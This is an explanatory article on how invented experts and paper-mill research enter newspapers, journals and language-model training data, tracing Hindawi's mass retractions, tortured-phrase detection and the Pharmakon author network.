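# Fabricated expert testimony and the integrity of the record that AI models learn from

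## How expert claims reach the public record and then language models

Fabricated expert testimony is published comment or research that relies on expertise somebody invented, bought or borrowed. It appears in newspapers, scientific journals and on Wikipedia. Developers train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on copies of all three, so an invented expert can affect a chatbot's answers as well as a reader's opinions.

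In 2026, for instance, Forbes, Vice, Tom's Guide and other outlets quoted a Dr Eleni Nicolaou, described as an art therapist from Cyprus, more than 30 times on topics including morning sunlight and home offices. Waugh (2026), in *Prominent art therapist quoted by Vice, Forbes and others is AI-generated*, found no sign of her practice online and could not verify that she exists. All her profiles led back to a shop that sells paint-by-numbers kits.

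*The record* is the published body of journals, reference works and news that people and AI models treat as evidence. A *fabricated expert* is a person presented as an authority who does not exist, lacks the claimed credentials, or never said what a publication attributes to them. Waugh's *Named* (2026) lists more than 50 apparently fake experts from the British press, counting only people who do not seem to exist and leaving out the many who exist but lack the knowledge they claim. In CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026), a writer recounts how a European journalist used AI to make up quotations from them. Searching for the person may be enough to expose a therapist who does not exist, but it does little against invented quotations from a real professor, who will have a university page and a long list of publications.

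A *paper mill* is a business that produces fake or low-grade research papers and sells authorship of them. A *sockpuppet* is one of several accounts that the same person or firm runs while posing as different people. Waugh attributes the fake experts in the British press to search-engine optimisation, since a link from a newspaper raises a shop's website in the search rankings, whatever the quotation next to it is about. Whoever pays may therefore not care whether the quotation persuades readers.

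### What a layperson has to go on

People cannot check most of what they believe about medicine or engines. The philosopher John Hardwig concluded that a layperson's trust in an expert is necessarily blind, and Tyler Burge argued that a hearer may accept what he is told unless he has stronger reasons not to. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, left open whether we have this entitlement by default, but pointed out how easily evidence about the speaker can cancel it. In his example, a driver sits in a parked car with his eyes shut while someone nearby describes the make and colour of the passing cars. The driver has some reason to believe the descriptions until he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is blindfolded.

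Goldman also separates being an expert from having the reputation of one. An expert has a substantial stock of true beliefs about a subject and the skill to apply them to new questions, while fabrication supplies only the reputation. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a layperson can use to tell the two apart: the arguments the experts give, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of their competence (including degrees and licences), their interests and biases, and their track records.

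An expert's arguments give laypeople limited help in judging expertise, because most of the premises are *esoteric*, Goldman's word for statements a layperson is in no position to check. Laypeople can sometimes observe how a debate goes, as when one side answers every objection and the other answers none. Goldman counts that as some evidence of superior knowledge, though he warns that a well-coached witness can look better informed than he is. Readers of a two-sentence quotation in a lifestyle article have no debate to observe.

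Experts' interests are often easier to find out about. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs. In that research, 38% of the studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

He thinks track records may be the best of the five kinds of evidence. Today only specialists can say whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there can check. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right, or keeps repairing engines that nobody else can fix, must know something special, and a layperson can tell this without having the same knowledge. If that person trains others, the trainees probably have the knowledge too. A diploma is evidence of expertise because a chain of training connects its holder to people who proved themselves, whereas an invented diploma looks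 the same in print but has no such chain behind it.

Goldman concedes that a layperson will only occasionally know an expert's track record. He was also writing about a choice between two experts who disagree. The reader of a wellness article is worse off in that respect, since the article usually includes no second expert who objects.

### Five voices or one

For Goldman, whether agreement among many experts can replace examining them individually depends on how they came to agree. A guru's obedient followers add no support to the guru's opinion, however many there are, and a rumour becomes no more credible when another person repeats it without checking.

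He makes the argument precise with Bayes' rule. Let H be a claim, and let X and Y stand for two experts' endorsements of it. A reader should multiply the prior odds on H by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the testimony if H is true divided by its probability if H is false. For two experts the ratio splits into two factors:

P(X and Y | H) / P(X and Y | not H) = [P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)]

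The right-hand factor measures how much more likely the second expert is to agree with the first when the claim is true than when it is false. If the second expert would agree equally often either way, the factor is 1 and the agreement adds no evidence. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". Someone who echoes a colleague 40% of the time, regardless of whether the claim is true, adds as little as someone who always does.

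For example, an unlikely claim might have prior odds of 1 to 99, and each expert might be four times as likely to testify for it if it is true as if it is false.

| Who endorses the claim | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert | 4 | 4 to 99 | about 4% |
| Five independent experts | 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 1,024 | 1,024 to 99 | about 91% |
| Five accounts run by one expert | 4 | 4 to 99 | about 4% |
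| Five accounts run by someone who would say it regardless | 1 | 1 to 99 | 1% |

Readers rarely know which row applies to them, and even a slight suspicion that the experts are not independent should sharply lower their confidence in a claim. Suppose each expert would endorse the claim 80% of the time if it were true and 20% if it were false, which gives the same ratio of four. Five independent experts would all endorse a false claim about once in 3,000 times, while one person with five accounts would endorse it from all five one time in five. A reader who sees a 10% chance that one person runs all five accounts should give the claim about a 16% chance of being true, down from 91%. Even a 1% chance of a single owner lowers that figure to about 59%.

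The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a reader with no information about whether experts are independent may presume that they are, and count how many hold each view. Goldman doubted this presumption because people in the same field so often share influences. The arithmetic above supports Goldman's view, at least where opening another account costs almost nothing.

Sources that seem independent can also depend on one another without anyone coordinating them. In *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) asked 20 versions of the Claude, GPT and Gemini models to make up experts, and found that the models repeatedly used a few names. When asked for a pair, Claude Sonnet 4 produced both Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen 23% of the time. That figure comes from only 30 prompts, and the pairing had almost disappeared from the newest Claude versions they tested, but the names had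 already spread. A Dr Elena Vasquez appears on a volcano website as a field researcher and on another site as a logician from MIT. Someone who looked her up might take the second site as confirmation of the first, although both probably got her from the same model.

The same search led Brzozowski and Chung to Zenodo, a research repository operated by the physics laboratory CERN. It held 1,655 papers under invented authors' names, attributed to two journals that do not exist. The most frequent name, Elena Vasquez, appeared on 77 of them. The papers were dated from 2020 to 2023, but according to server timestamps, nearly all were registered in March and April 2026. Each had a genuine DOI, the permanent identifier that scholarly databases use to track papers, so any database that collects DOI records can pick them up.

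### From web page to model

A *training corpus* is the text from which a language model learns. Many developers start theirs from *Common Crawl*, a public archive of web pages. Most companies don't disclose the rest of their methods, but the Allen Institute for AI releases its data and code, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes each step in enough detail to follow a newspaper article through the process.

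First, a crawler visits the article's address and saves the page. Olmo 3's developers took 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl snapshots, the latest from December 2024. Software then extracts the text, dropping menus and layout code. What survives depends on how the page delivers its content. Readers' comments are usually in the saved page as plain text, but Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found that automated advertisements load separately and so never reach Common Crawl's copy.

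Olmo 3's developers next filtered out spam, adult sites, pages that were too short or too repetitive, and pages not in English, which left 38.8 billion documents. Removing duplicates reduced that to 9.7 billion. A classifier then scored each document for quality, and the developers drew more heavily on those that scored higher. The final mix used about 3.15 billion web documents, roughly one in eighty of those they started with.

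None of these steps involves checking whether a quoted person exists. The quality classifier learned to distinguish helpful explanations and chatbot conversations from ordinary web text, so its score reflects how a document reads. As Graf and colleagues point out, standard filters also work on whole documents. An invented quotation in an otherwise respectable article is therefore kept or removed along with the article.

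Removing duplicates solves only a small part of the sockpuppet problem, because it compares documents by their wording, not their origins. If ten websites carry the same press release word for word, the process keeps one copy. But if five journalists each write a fresh article around the same invented therapist, all five articles stay in the corpus, as in the table's bottom row.

*Pretraining* is the first and largest round of learning. The model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text and adjusts its internal numbers, or weights, to predict better. Olmo 3 trained on up to 5.9 trillion fragments, about three quarters of them from Common Crawl web pages, and then had a shorter round on selected material such as mathematics, code and general-knowledge questions. *Post-training* is a later, smaller round that shapes how the model answers, using worked examples, comparisons between better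 and worse replies, and rewards. It does not include a review of the web pages used in pretraining.

The copies are often old by the time anyone uses them. Ettinger and colleagues used a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia in work they published in December 2025. That copy could still contain a hoax that Wikipedia's editors deleted in April 2023.

*Retrieval* is the other route. When someone asks a question, the chatbot runs a search, fetches a few pages and uses their text to compose its answer. The pages need not have been in any training corpus, so a fake expert can turn up in an answer on the same day they first appear online. Retrieval is also much easier to correct. A search company can block a bad page tomorrow, and later answers won't draw on it. Learned content stays in the model until its developer retrains or corrects it. Deleting the original article doesn't help, because the model no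 longer uses it, and the weights contain no single entry for the article that a developer could erase. Graf and colleagues note that the remedy may be to retrain the model from scratch.

*Contamination* means false or fabricated material in a training corpus or in retrieved pages, whether it got there by accident or on purpose. *Poisoning* is deliberate contamination meant to change how a model behaves. A shop that invents a therapist to get links from newspapers may contaminate a corpus without intending to affect language models.

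The useful questions about any case of fabricated expertise are how it got into the record, what exposed it, how long that took, and what evidence shows that it reached a model. The delay matters because each crawl before the exposure can make another copy, which a later correction to the original will not change.

Whether a claim reached a language model is the hardest question to answer. Finding the page in Common Crawl is not enough, since most pages there never make it into a given training corpus. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) tracked the output of Nepenthes, a tool that serves crawlers a maze of machine-generated nonsense. Common Crawl captured 53 of its pages in 2025. A search of FineWeb, a public training corpus, found one of them, with a timestamp that matched the Common Crawl capture to the second. The page included the phrase "largely outside of the population of Las Vegas", and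 FineWeb's language filter had scored it as English with 98.5% confidence.

That is about the strongest evidence available that a page entered a corpus, but it doesn't show that any model learned something from the page. To show that, someone has to question a model with its search tool switched off and see whether it repeats the false claim. A link to the page in a chatbot's answer is good evidence of retrieval but little evidence of training. When a developer keeps its corpus private, outsiders can examine only the model's answers.

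## How paper mills entered Hindawi's special issues and were found

Between 2022 and 2024 the American academic publisher Wiley retracted more than 11,300 papers, a scale no publisher had reached before. Most were from Hindawi, a company Wiley had bought in 2021. A *retraction* is a journal's formal notice that readers should no longer rely on a published paper.

A paper mill's customer is usually a real person buying a publication, whereas the fake therapists in newspapers needed only a name and a quotation. Goldman's layperson, or a promotion committee, would judge whether someone is an expert partly by their list of publications.

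### What a mill sells

*BuyTheBy* (Richardson, Hong and Abalkina, 2026) collects 18,710 advertisements from seven mills, which appear to operate from India, Iraq, Uzbekistan, Latvia, Russia, Ukraine and Kazakhstan. Three mills advertise in public channels on the messaging app Telegram and four on their own websites. An advertisement typically gives a paper's topic, the target journal or its rank, and a price for each place in the author list. Mills repeat and revise their offers, so the collection holds 51,812 dated prices.

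| Place in the author list | Median price | Highest price |
|---|---|---|
| First | $788 | $5,631 |
| Second | $676 | $5,068 |
| Third | $570 | $4,505 |
| Fourth | $560 | $3,379 |
| Fifth | $420 | $1,800 |

A mill that sold five places at the median prices would take in about $3,000. One mill offered a journal editor that much for every paper the editor accepted, according to a 2024 investigation that Richardson, Hong and Abalkina cite. A mill paying such bribes would have to charge well above the median to make a profit.

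These are asking prices, and nobody knows how many customers paid them. The collectors chose channels that were public and easy to process, so the sample isn't representative, and nearly half of the priced places come from the Russian business. That business noticed that researchers were watching it and added 17,763 fake contracts to its website, with titles adapted from published papers. The researchers could identify the fakes because they listed a price of zero and their purchase buttons didn't work.

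Some mills sell more than papers. The Indian mill offered 13 kinds of product, including textbook authorship, a share in patents and two "national" awards.

Demand comes from the way institutions count publications. About 64% of the advertisements mention Scopus, a database that lists journals meeting its standards, and 27% mention its competitor Web of Science. Some universities give staff credit only for papers in listed journals, so the listing is much of what the customer is paying for. In Sami's *Behind China's retractions, a paper-mill economy built on incentives*, Ivan Oransky, who co-founded the news site Retraction Watch, explains Chinese demand the same way. He argues that bad behaviour is no surprise when a career depends on how often someone publishes, where, and how many others cite them.

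Buying papers may be common in some places. Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing*, cite a survey of medical residents at large hospitals in southwest China in which 46.7% admitted to buying or selling papers, letting someone else write their papers, or writing papers for others.

### The way into a special issue

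A *special issue* is a collection of papers on one theme that a journal publishes alongside its regular issues. An outside researcher, the guest editor, proposes the theme, solicits papers and oversees their review. Hindawi's journals were free to read and earned a fee from authors for each accepted paper. According to HEPI's *Trouble at paper mill*, the company was already notorious in the mid-2010s for persistent emails that used special issues and fast publication to attract authors.

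Staff at Wiley later described how mills exploited this arrangement. Flintoft, MacCallum and colleagues (2023), in *Tackling publication manipulation at scale*, set out the usual steps:

1. The mill finds a guest editor. It can invent one, steal a real researcher's identity, or pay a genuine academic, whose real credentials hide the fact that they know little about the theme.
2. This editor proposes a special issue on a theme broad enough to fit papers on almost anything.
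3. The mill writes papers that will look plausible to a non-specialist, and adds irrelevant citations to raise the citation counts of its customers.
4. It submits them under invented, stolen or paying authors' names. It may also recruit real authors who will pay for a quick route to publication.
5. Reviewers who are fake or in on the scheme send in reports, many of them copied from other reports.
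6. The guest editor accepts the papers, and the mill collects from the authors. It may still be selling places while the review goes on.

Peer review is supposed to give a paper several independent readers. When one business controls the editor and the reviewers, three approvals are no better evidence than one, as in Goldman's example of the guru and his followers. Nobody reading the published paper can see this, because the journal doesn't print the reviewers' names.

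Stolen identities can also mislead investigators. A PhD student at Hong Kong Polytechnic University appeared as a guest editor at two Hindawi journals and seemed to have approved many nonsensical manuscripts. The university investigated and concluded that someone else had used his name.

Some intermediaries openly offered guaranteed acceptance. A guest post on For Better Science (2022) quotes an agency that promised customers "100% acceptance" once a paper had passed the agency's preliminary review and the authors had made the changes its editor requested.

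Hindawi checked guest editors partly by hand and partly with commercial databases that many publishers use. Flintoft and colleagues found that members of the rings had entered those databases too. Some of these services rank reviewers by the number of reviews they have completed, so a fake reviewer who files many reports can look unusually reliable, and other publishers may then invite him.

Papers from a mill tend to arrive together. In *The Hindawi Files. Part 2*, jamesclaims describes what two outside researchers found in the Hindawi journal *Wireless Communications and Mobile Computing*. Dorothy Bishop, an Oxford psychologist, calculated that papers in one special issue took about 20 days on average from submission to revised version. In that time an editor has to find reviewers and wait for their reports, and the authors have to respond. Nick Wise, then at Cambridge, found that 51 of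 the contact addresses in a special issue of 62 papers came from Ma'anshan University, where none of those authors worked. Many of the addresses were almost in numerical sequence, as if somebody had bought them as a block. The journal's output had grown from about 200 papers a year to 2,429 in 2022, according to Times Higher Education's *Beware ballooning publication rates, says research fraudbuster* (2022).

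Some of the papers had errors that an attentive reviewer would have caught. Elisabeth Bik, a microbiologist known for spotting manipulated images, describes several in Science Integrity Digest's *Hindawi's mass retraction of "Special Issues" papers* (2023). One, in a journal about medical imaging, has a title about treating sores and a conclusion about severe acne. Its patients are aged 40 to 79 and have acne on their legs, and a reference for their healing rate leads to a paper on foam rolling and stretching. Another describes newborns admitted to "XXX Hospital", which looks like a blank the mill left for the customer to fill in.

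### From 511 papers to more than 11,300

Wiley completed its $298 million purchase of Hindawi in January 2021. In April 2022, the chief editor of a Hindawi journal raised concerns about papers in one special issue. The company's research integrity staff investigated that journal and then searched for the same people elsewhere. By September they had listed 511 papers in 16 journals for retraction, Retraction Watch reported that month.

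Hindawi stopped publishing special issues on 14 October 2022. From January to March 2023 it developed a new procedure for investigating papers, because the usual one, in which a journal's editors investigate a paper or a small group of papers, would have taken far too long. Contractors with PhDs answered a questionnaire about each paper. At least two people assessed each paper, and a third did so if they disagreed. The answers added up to a score, and Hindawi retracted any paper whose score passed a set threshold.

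In April 2023 the company announced 1,200 more retractions. In August Bik searched its website and counted 3,936 retractions so far that year, compared with an average of 26 a year from 2009 to 2019. By December the year's total had passed 8,000, more than all publishers together had retracted in any previous year, according to Retraction Watch's *Hindawi reveals process for retracting more than 8,000 paper mill articles* (2023). Wiley put its lost revenue for the financial year at $35–40 million and said it would stop using the Hindawi name.

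The figure of more than 11,300 dates from May 2024 and covers two years. It comes from a Wiley spokesperson quoted in a Wall Street Journal report, which NAICU's *Flood of Fake Science Forces Multiple Journal Closures* (2024) summarises. Wiley had already closed four journals and was closing 19 more, all formerly Hindawi's.

It is less clear how far fraud caused those closures. Wiley accepted that paper mills had affected some of the 19 journals but pointed to other reasons, such as low numbers of submissions (UKSG, 2024). King (2024) reports in *Wiley close 19 journals from Hindawi takeover* that the company called the closures normal business practice. Fraud and low submissions are hard to separate as causes, since researchers have good reason to avoid a journal that has just retracted hundreds of papers.

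### How outsiders found the papers

A *tortured phrase* is a standard technical term garbled by paraphrasing software. Mills copy text from published papers, and the software replaces words with synonyms so that plagiarism checkers won't recognise the source. It also replaces words in fixed terms that have no synonyms. Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov (2021), in *Tortured phrases*, collected examples such as these:

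| Phrase in a published paper | Standard term |
|---|---|
| counterfeit consciousness | artificial intelligence |
| irregular timberland | random forest |
| flag to clamor | signal to noise |
| haze figuring | cloud computing |
| credulous Bayes | naïve Bayes |
| subterranean insect state | ant colony |

A specialist who has read and cites the literature has no reason to call a random forest (a common statistical method) an "irregular timberland". The phrase is therefore a clue to how someone produced the text, and people can find it with a search engine even if they don't understand the subject.

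The three researchers built a public website to do this, the Problematic Paper Screener. Every day, it searches for each known phrase, or "fingerprint", in Dimensions, an academic search engine that indexes the full text of papers, and lists the matching papers with the phrases found in each. People then read the papers and post what they find on PubPeer, a website where anyone can comment on published research. A reader who opens a paper because of "irregular timberland" may notice another odd phrase further down. Once the team adds that phrase to the list, the next search finds papers that contain it but none of the earlier phrases. Cabanac (2022) calls this snowballing in *Decontamination of the scientific literature*.

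*The 'Problematic Paper Screener' automatically selects suspect publications for post-publication (re)assessment* (Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov, 2022) reported 276 tortured phrases and 1,694 papers containing them as of October 2021. By February 2025, the counts had risen to 6,545 phrases and 18,582 papers, according to *Unveiling tortured phrases in Humanities and Social Sciences* (2025).

A match is only a reason to read the paper. "Enormous information" can be a mangled "big data", but it can also be ordinary English. Dimensions ignores punctuation, so a search can match words from two separate sentences. Papers about tortured phrases match too. *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"* (2025) quotes so many that its author expected the Screener to list it, and relied on human readers to clear it. Reading is the slow part. In October 2021, the site listed 2,088 suspect papers,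 including some made by nonsense generators, and 1,344 of them had not yet been assessed.

In May 2021, more than a year before Hindawi announced any retractions, Cabanac and colleagues searched for 30 tortured phrases and found the most matching papers in *Microprocessors and Microsystems*, a journal published by the Dutch company Elsevier. They then compared the dates printed on the journal's articles. The median time from submission to acceptance fell from 161 days in 2018–2020 to 25 days in early 2021. In one group of 30 papers, all had the same submission, revision and acceptance dates to within a day, and 26 belonged to special issues.

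Other outsiders used different clues. A guest post on For Better Science (2023) describes linking papers through irrelevant citations, because papers from the same mill often cite the same unrelated work. *Identifying Fabricated Networks within Authorship-for-Sale Enterprises* (2024) describes a method for finding researchers whose lists of co-authors suggest they bought authorship, then checking the results against the tortured-phrase list and known retractions.

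All these methods depend on mistakes that a mill could avoid, for example by using better paraphrasing software that leaves "random forest" unchanged. But papers already in print keep their errors, and searches still find them. Retraction Watch's *'Cerebral torment'* (2026) reported that in October 2026 IOP Publishing retracted nearly 100 papers from three of its conference proceedings, including one that referred to "savvy lattices" and "shrewd homes".

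### What the publisher could see

Hindawi identified the first 511 suspect papers from reviewers' behaviour alone. Its staff had recently built dashboards showing review activity across all its journals. They found reports with duplicated text, a few people who had written very large numbers of reviews, and reviewers who replied extremely quickly. Starting with those reviewers, staff could trace others who kept appearing on the same manuscripts, and then every paper the group had handled, including ones not yet published.

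Outsiders could not have found these papers in the same way. A paper in clear English, with plausible data and a normal author list, gives them little evidence of misconduct even if the guest editor wrote all the reviews. They also could not stop manuscripts that were still under review.

But Hindawi's own records covered only its own journals, so it could not tell from them that a paper shared an image or a run of garbled text with one at Elsevier, whereas the sleuths compared papers from every publisher. A list of suspicious reviewers also does not show what is wrong with a paper's content. When Hindawi scaled up its investigation in 2023, it drew on a list of PubPeer comments compiled by a sleuth who writes as Smut Clyde. Flintoft and colleagues thank him and several others by name.

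Accounts differ on who noticed first. Hindawi says its investigation began with the chief editor's concerns in April 2022, while jamesclaims argues that the publishers had no excuse for taking so long. PubPeer's staff told him that users had left more than 2,000 comments on Hindawi papers before August 2022. One, from August 2021, listed tortured phrases in a 2020 paper. Wiley and Hindawi had both said that they did not actively monitor PubPeer and investigated only when someone contacted them.

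Those comments show that the warning signs were public well before Hindawi acted on them. Some may have concerned ordinary errors, so the total doesn't show how many mill papers outsiders had found. The chief editor's complaint may have mattered more because it reached people who could open the reviewer files.

### Editors, shared images and moving targets

Richardson, Hong and colleagues tested whether outsiders could find compromised editors without reviewer records. A few journals name the editor who handled each paper, including *PLOS ONE*, a large general science journal that had published 276,956 articles and retracted 702. Editors who accept many papers will have some retractions by chance, and retraction rates vary from year to year. So for each of 18,329 editors, the researchers calculated the probability of having at least that many retractions by chance, given how many papers the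 editor accepted each year and the journal's retraction rate for that year.

At the journal's overall retraction rate of about 0.25%, an editor who had accepted 100 papers would have 0.25 retractions on average. The chance of having five or more would be about seven in a million.

With so many editors, a plain 5% threshold could wrongly flag around 900 of them, so the researchers used a stricter rule under which, on average, no more than about 5% of the flagged editors would be false alarms. They flagged 22 editors for retractions and 33 for papers that had drawn PubPeer comments. Adding editors whose own papers went to flagged editors unusually often brought the group to 45 people. This group made up 0.25% of the journal's editors and handled 1.3% of its articles, but 30.2% of its retracted ones.

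Part of that concentration arises because the method selects people with many retractions, but the links between them are more informative. Twenty-five of the 45 had also written papers that *PLOS ONE* retracted. From 2020 to 2023, members of one cluster, spread across four countries, sent most of their own submissions to one another. The journal has since retracted more than half of the papers that these members accepted.

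The researchers ran the same test on the ten Hindawi journals with the most retracted and criticised papers and flagged 53 editors for retractions. They could do this because Hindawi let anyone download its articles and editors' names in bulk. Wiley has since withdrawn that download, so the test would now be harder for outsiders to repeat.

Being flagged does not prove collusion, because a careless editor, or one in a field that mills favour, could have a similar record. Richardson, Hong and colleagues tried to allow for differences between fields, but had enough data only for cell biology, where the results held up.

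Their second test examined reused images, since a photograph of cells from one experiment should not reappear as the result of another. They used PubPeer reports to build a network of 2,213 articles, with 4,188 links between pairs that shared an image. The largest connected group contained 622 articles. If individual authors had each been borrowing pictures, the copies should have been scattered across years and publishers, whereas a mill producing papers in batches from a stock of images should have left tightly linked clusters, each from about the same time and a few publishers.

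To measure the scatter they used Shannon entropy, which is zero when all the articles in a cluster share one year and rises as they spread over more years:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the cluster's articles from year i. A cluster spread evenly over eight years would score 3. Nearly all the real clusters were far more concentrated by year and publisher than chance would produce. This is good evidence that the articles were produced in batches, though it can't show whether a company or an informal group of colleagues produced them. Journals had retracted only 34.1% of the articles.

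Paper mills switch to other journals when the ones they use become unusable. The Academic Research and Development Association (ARDA) lists journals in which it guarantees publication. Archived copies of its website show 14 journals in January 2018 and 86 in March 2024. One of the listed journals, which covers HIV/AIDS care, had published an article on roasting hazelnuts. Scopus later dropped 33.3% of the Scopus-listed journals that ARDA offered in 2020, compared with 0.5% of Scopus journals generally. ARDA then removed the dropped journals from its website and added new ones.

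### Confirmed retractions and estimated totals

The confirmed total of more than 11,300 retractions may include papers that nobody bought. Hindawi said in its standard retraction notice that investigators had found one or more of six signs of manipulation, such as irrelevant citations or compromised peer review, but had not investigated whether the authors knew. A researcher who sent honest work to a corrupt guest editor could have received the same notice as a mill's customer.

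The count is also too low, since many similar papers are still in print. jamesclaims searched Hindawi's archive for "bosom", which paraphrasing software often substitutes for "breast", and quickly found unretracted papers on "bosom tumor". These papers later appeared unchanged on Wiley's website.

Richardson, Hong and colleagues made a wider count by combining specialists' lists, including the Screener's, into a set of 32,786 suspected mill papers. They found 29,956 of these in a large open index of research, and publishers had retracted 8,589 of those, or 28.7%. They estimate that only about a quarter of suspected papers will ever be retracted if current trends continue.

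Wiley alone had withdrawn more papers than that by May 2024, so the combined list probably misses many that a publisher can find. That would fit with how Hindawi identified its first 511 papers, using reviewer records that no one compiling a list could see.

The researchers also compared how fast different kinds of paper were increasing. If a count doubles every T years, it grows by a factor of 2^(1/T) each year:

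| Papers counted by year of publication | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| All scientific papers | 15.0 years | 5% |
| Papers with PubPeer comments | 3.6 years | 21% |
| Retracted papers | 3.3 years | 23% |
| Suspected mill papers | 1.5 years | 59% |

At these rates, the total number of papers would double in 15 years, while the number of suspected papers would grow about 1,000-fold. This cannot continue indefinitely, because suspected papers are part of the total. The table describes the recent past and is a poor guide to the 2030s.

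It may not describe the past perfectly either, because the lists contain only the fraud that people have looked for and found. They will show more of it in the years and fields that sleuths have searched hardest. Richardson, Hong and colleagues accept that large-scale fraud may always have existed and only recently come to light. They also report that specialists generally agree that most mill papers remain undetected, but nobody can say how many without thoroughly checking a random sample of papers.

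Some publishers have said that up to one in seven of the manuscripts they receive probably comes from a paper mill. This isn't the share of published papers that are fake, because editors reject many manuscripts and the figure depends on what a screening tool treats as suspicious.

The Taylor & Francis journal *Bioengineered* has papers at several of these stages at once. It began investigating in 2021, after a jump in submissions and in requests to change a paper's authors during review. A mill would need such changes if it sold authorship after submitting the paper. Web of Science put the journal on hold in 2024 and removed it in May 2025. That year, after an analysis led by the Dutch biomedical scientist René Aquarius, the publisher attached an "under investigation" notice to more than 1,000 articles and stopped taking submissions. In October 2026, five years after the first concerns,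 it retracted 119 papers, according to Retraction Watch's *Bioengineered retracts 119 more papers as investigation continues* (2026).

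## What happened to paper-mill articles after publication

Most suspected mill papers are still in print, where doctors, inventors and officials can cite them. Researchers have followed one group of papers for several years because an apparently fictitious network of authors, the Pharmakon Neuroscience Research Network, links them.

### How a complaint on Twitter exposed Pharmakon

In March 2022 an academic complained on Twitter that a paper in another journal had plagiarised theirs, and that neither the editors nor the publisher would respond. Leslie McIntosh, who ran a company that makes software for checking research papers, looked at the alleged copy. A corresponding author had given two Hotmail addresses that were identical except that one had a dash between the names and the other had an underscore. The paper credited a funder, Pharmakon, that was not listed in a standard register of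 research organisations.

For *Beyond Retractions*, McIntosh, Sinclair and Linacre (2026) searched the full text of papers in the Dimensions database for "Pharmakon Neuroscience" and found 140 documents. They excluded retraction notices, papers linked to the network only through a peer reviewer, and a few others, which left 120 publications with 312 authors in 40 countries.

Several features of these papers suggest that somebody was selling or trading authorship. Most of the authors were early in their careers, and the author lists were unusually long for the field. Of the 232 organisations they gave as affiliations, 51 were not academic, including hotels and private addresses. Facebook posts invited people to contribute to "special issues" under the Pharmakon name. Md. Sahab Uddin was an author of all the publications, and his public profile listed 343 verified peer reviews while he was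 still a graduate student.

This evidence is circumstantial. *Beyond Retractions* reports no price list or payment, unlike the advertisements in *BuyTheBy*, and treats the sale of authorship as one possible motive among several. In an earlier conference abstract, *How a Questionable Research Network Manipulated Scholarly Publishing*, McIntosh, Draux and colleagues used the cautious term "questionable network" because the group seemed to have grown too fast for ordinary collaboration. They also warned against holding one person responsible for everything.

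Uddin did not answer three messages from the investigators in May 2022. They then wrote to the University of Hong Kong, where he was a PhD student, and he replied the same day. According to Digital Science's *Inside story*, he apologised and said the earlier emails had gone to his junk folder, but gave few details. The university investigated and said he had admitted copying 60 of the 180 papers he had published in the previous few years. He withdrew from his PhD. Digital Science, which owns Dimensions and employs McIntosh, says paraphrasing software helped the copies get past plagiarism checkers.

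Some of the other authors may have done nothing wrong. One researcher with more than $50 million in grants appears on a single Pharmakon paper. Ellis (2025) reports in *Digital Science investigation shows millions of taxpayers' money has been awarded* that it is unclear whether he knowingly took part. McIntosh told Ellis that a few authors may not know their names are on the papers.

By early 2026, publishers had retracted only three of the papers that mention Pharmakon. Springer Nature, Hindawi and Elsevier had withdrawn one each.

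### Patents, guidelines and policy documents

*Tracing high-profile attention to questionable research* (McIntosh, August 2026) reported on a much larger set of nearly 2,000 publications. Patents had cited 480 of them (about 24%), policy documents 57 (about 3%) and clinical guidelines 12 (about 0.6%).

Retraction Watch's *Paper mill studies get cited by clinical guidelines, policy docs and more* (2026) describes these as papers with at least one coauthor who lists Pharmakon as an affiliation. But the search in *Beyond Retractions* found only 140 documents that mention the network. The most likely explanation is that the larger set includes other papers by the same people. If so, many of those other papers may be honest work. McIntosh and colleagues had already cautioned that they did not know whether the authors' other publications were legitimate. In that case, at most 480 mill papers in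 the set were cited in patents, and the real number could be much lower.

McIntosh argues that questionable research is as likely as other literature to shape policy, clinical guidance and product development. *Machine Learning to Promote Translational Research* (2024) allows a rough comparison for patents. It counted 43,091 British papers on dementia from 1990 to 2023, and patents had cited 3,026 of them, or 7%. The Pharmakon figure is more than three times as high, which suggests that the authors' connection with the network did little to keep their work out of patents. It doesn't show that inventors prefer dubious papers, because the two sets differ in subject, country and date, and many Pharmakon authors wrote about drugs, which companies patent.

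A citation does not show that a paper changed a decision. For example, patent examiners can add references that the inventor never read. *Comparing scientific and technological impact of biomedical research* (2018) counts examiners' and applicants' citations together, on the grounds that both may indicate a paper's impact. A mill may also have been involved in some of the patents, since the Indian mill in *BuyTheBy* sold shares in patents as well as papers.

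The 12 papers cited in clinical guidelines may matter more than the 480 cited in patents, because doctors act on guidelines. But a guideline committee might cite a paper as background, or to explain why it gave the paper no weight. Measuring a paper's influence would require finding the recommendation it supports and checking whether that recommendation would stand without it. A recommendation based on 40 studies probably would, but one based on two might not.

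Citations in other research papers are weaker evidence still, because mills manufacture them. Rediff's *Study Uncovers Widespread Citation Manipulation By Research Paper Mills* (2026) describes an analysis of more than 33,000 cancer journal articles in which the suspect papers had unusually many citations but few readers. The 120 Pharmakon publications also had many citations (a median of 41), and only five had none. Mills have much less control over who writes clinical guidelines, so a citation in a guideline is more likely to come from someone who took the paper for ordinary research.

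Most of the authors also kept publishing after exposure. Of the 278 McIntosh traced, more than 90% published after 2022, and 23% had a link to a grant. Some of these authors may be innocent, so the figures don't measure how often funders rewarded misconduct.

### The first 1,182 retractions

Candal-Pedreira, Ross and colleagues (2022), in *Retracted papers originating from paper mills*, collected all 1,182 papers that the Retraction Watch database had listed by June 2022 as retracted for coming from a mill. The count includes only mill papers that journals caught. The earliest was published in 2004, but journals retracted none until 2016. In 2021, mill papers made up 772 of 3,544 retractions, or 21.8%.

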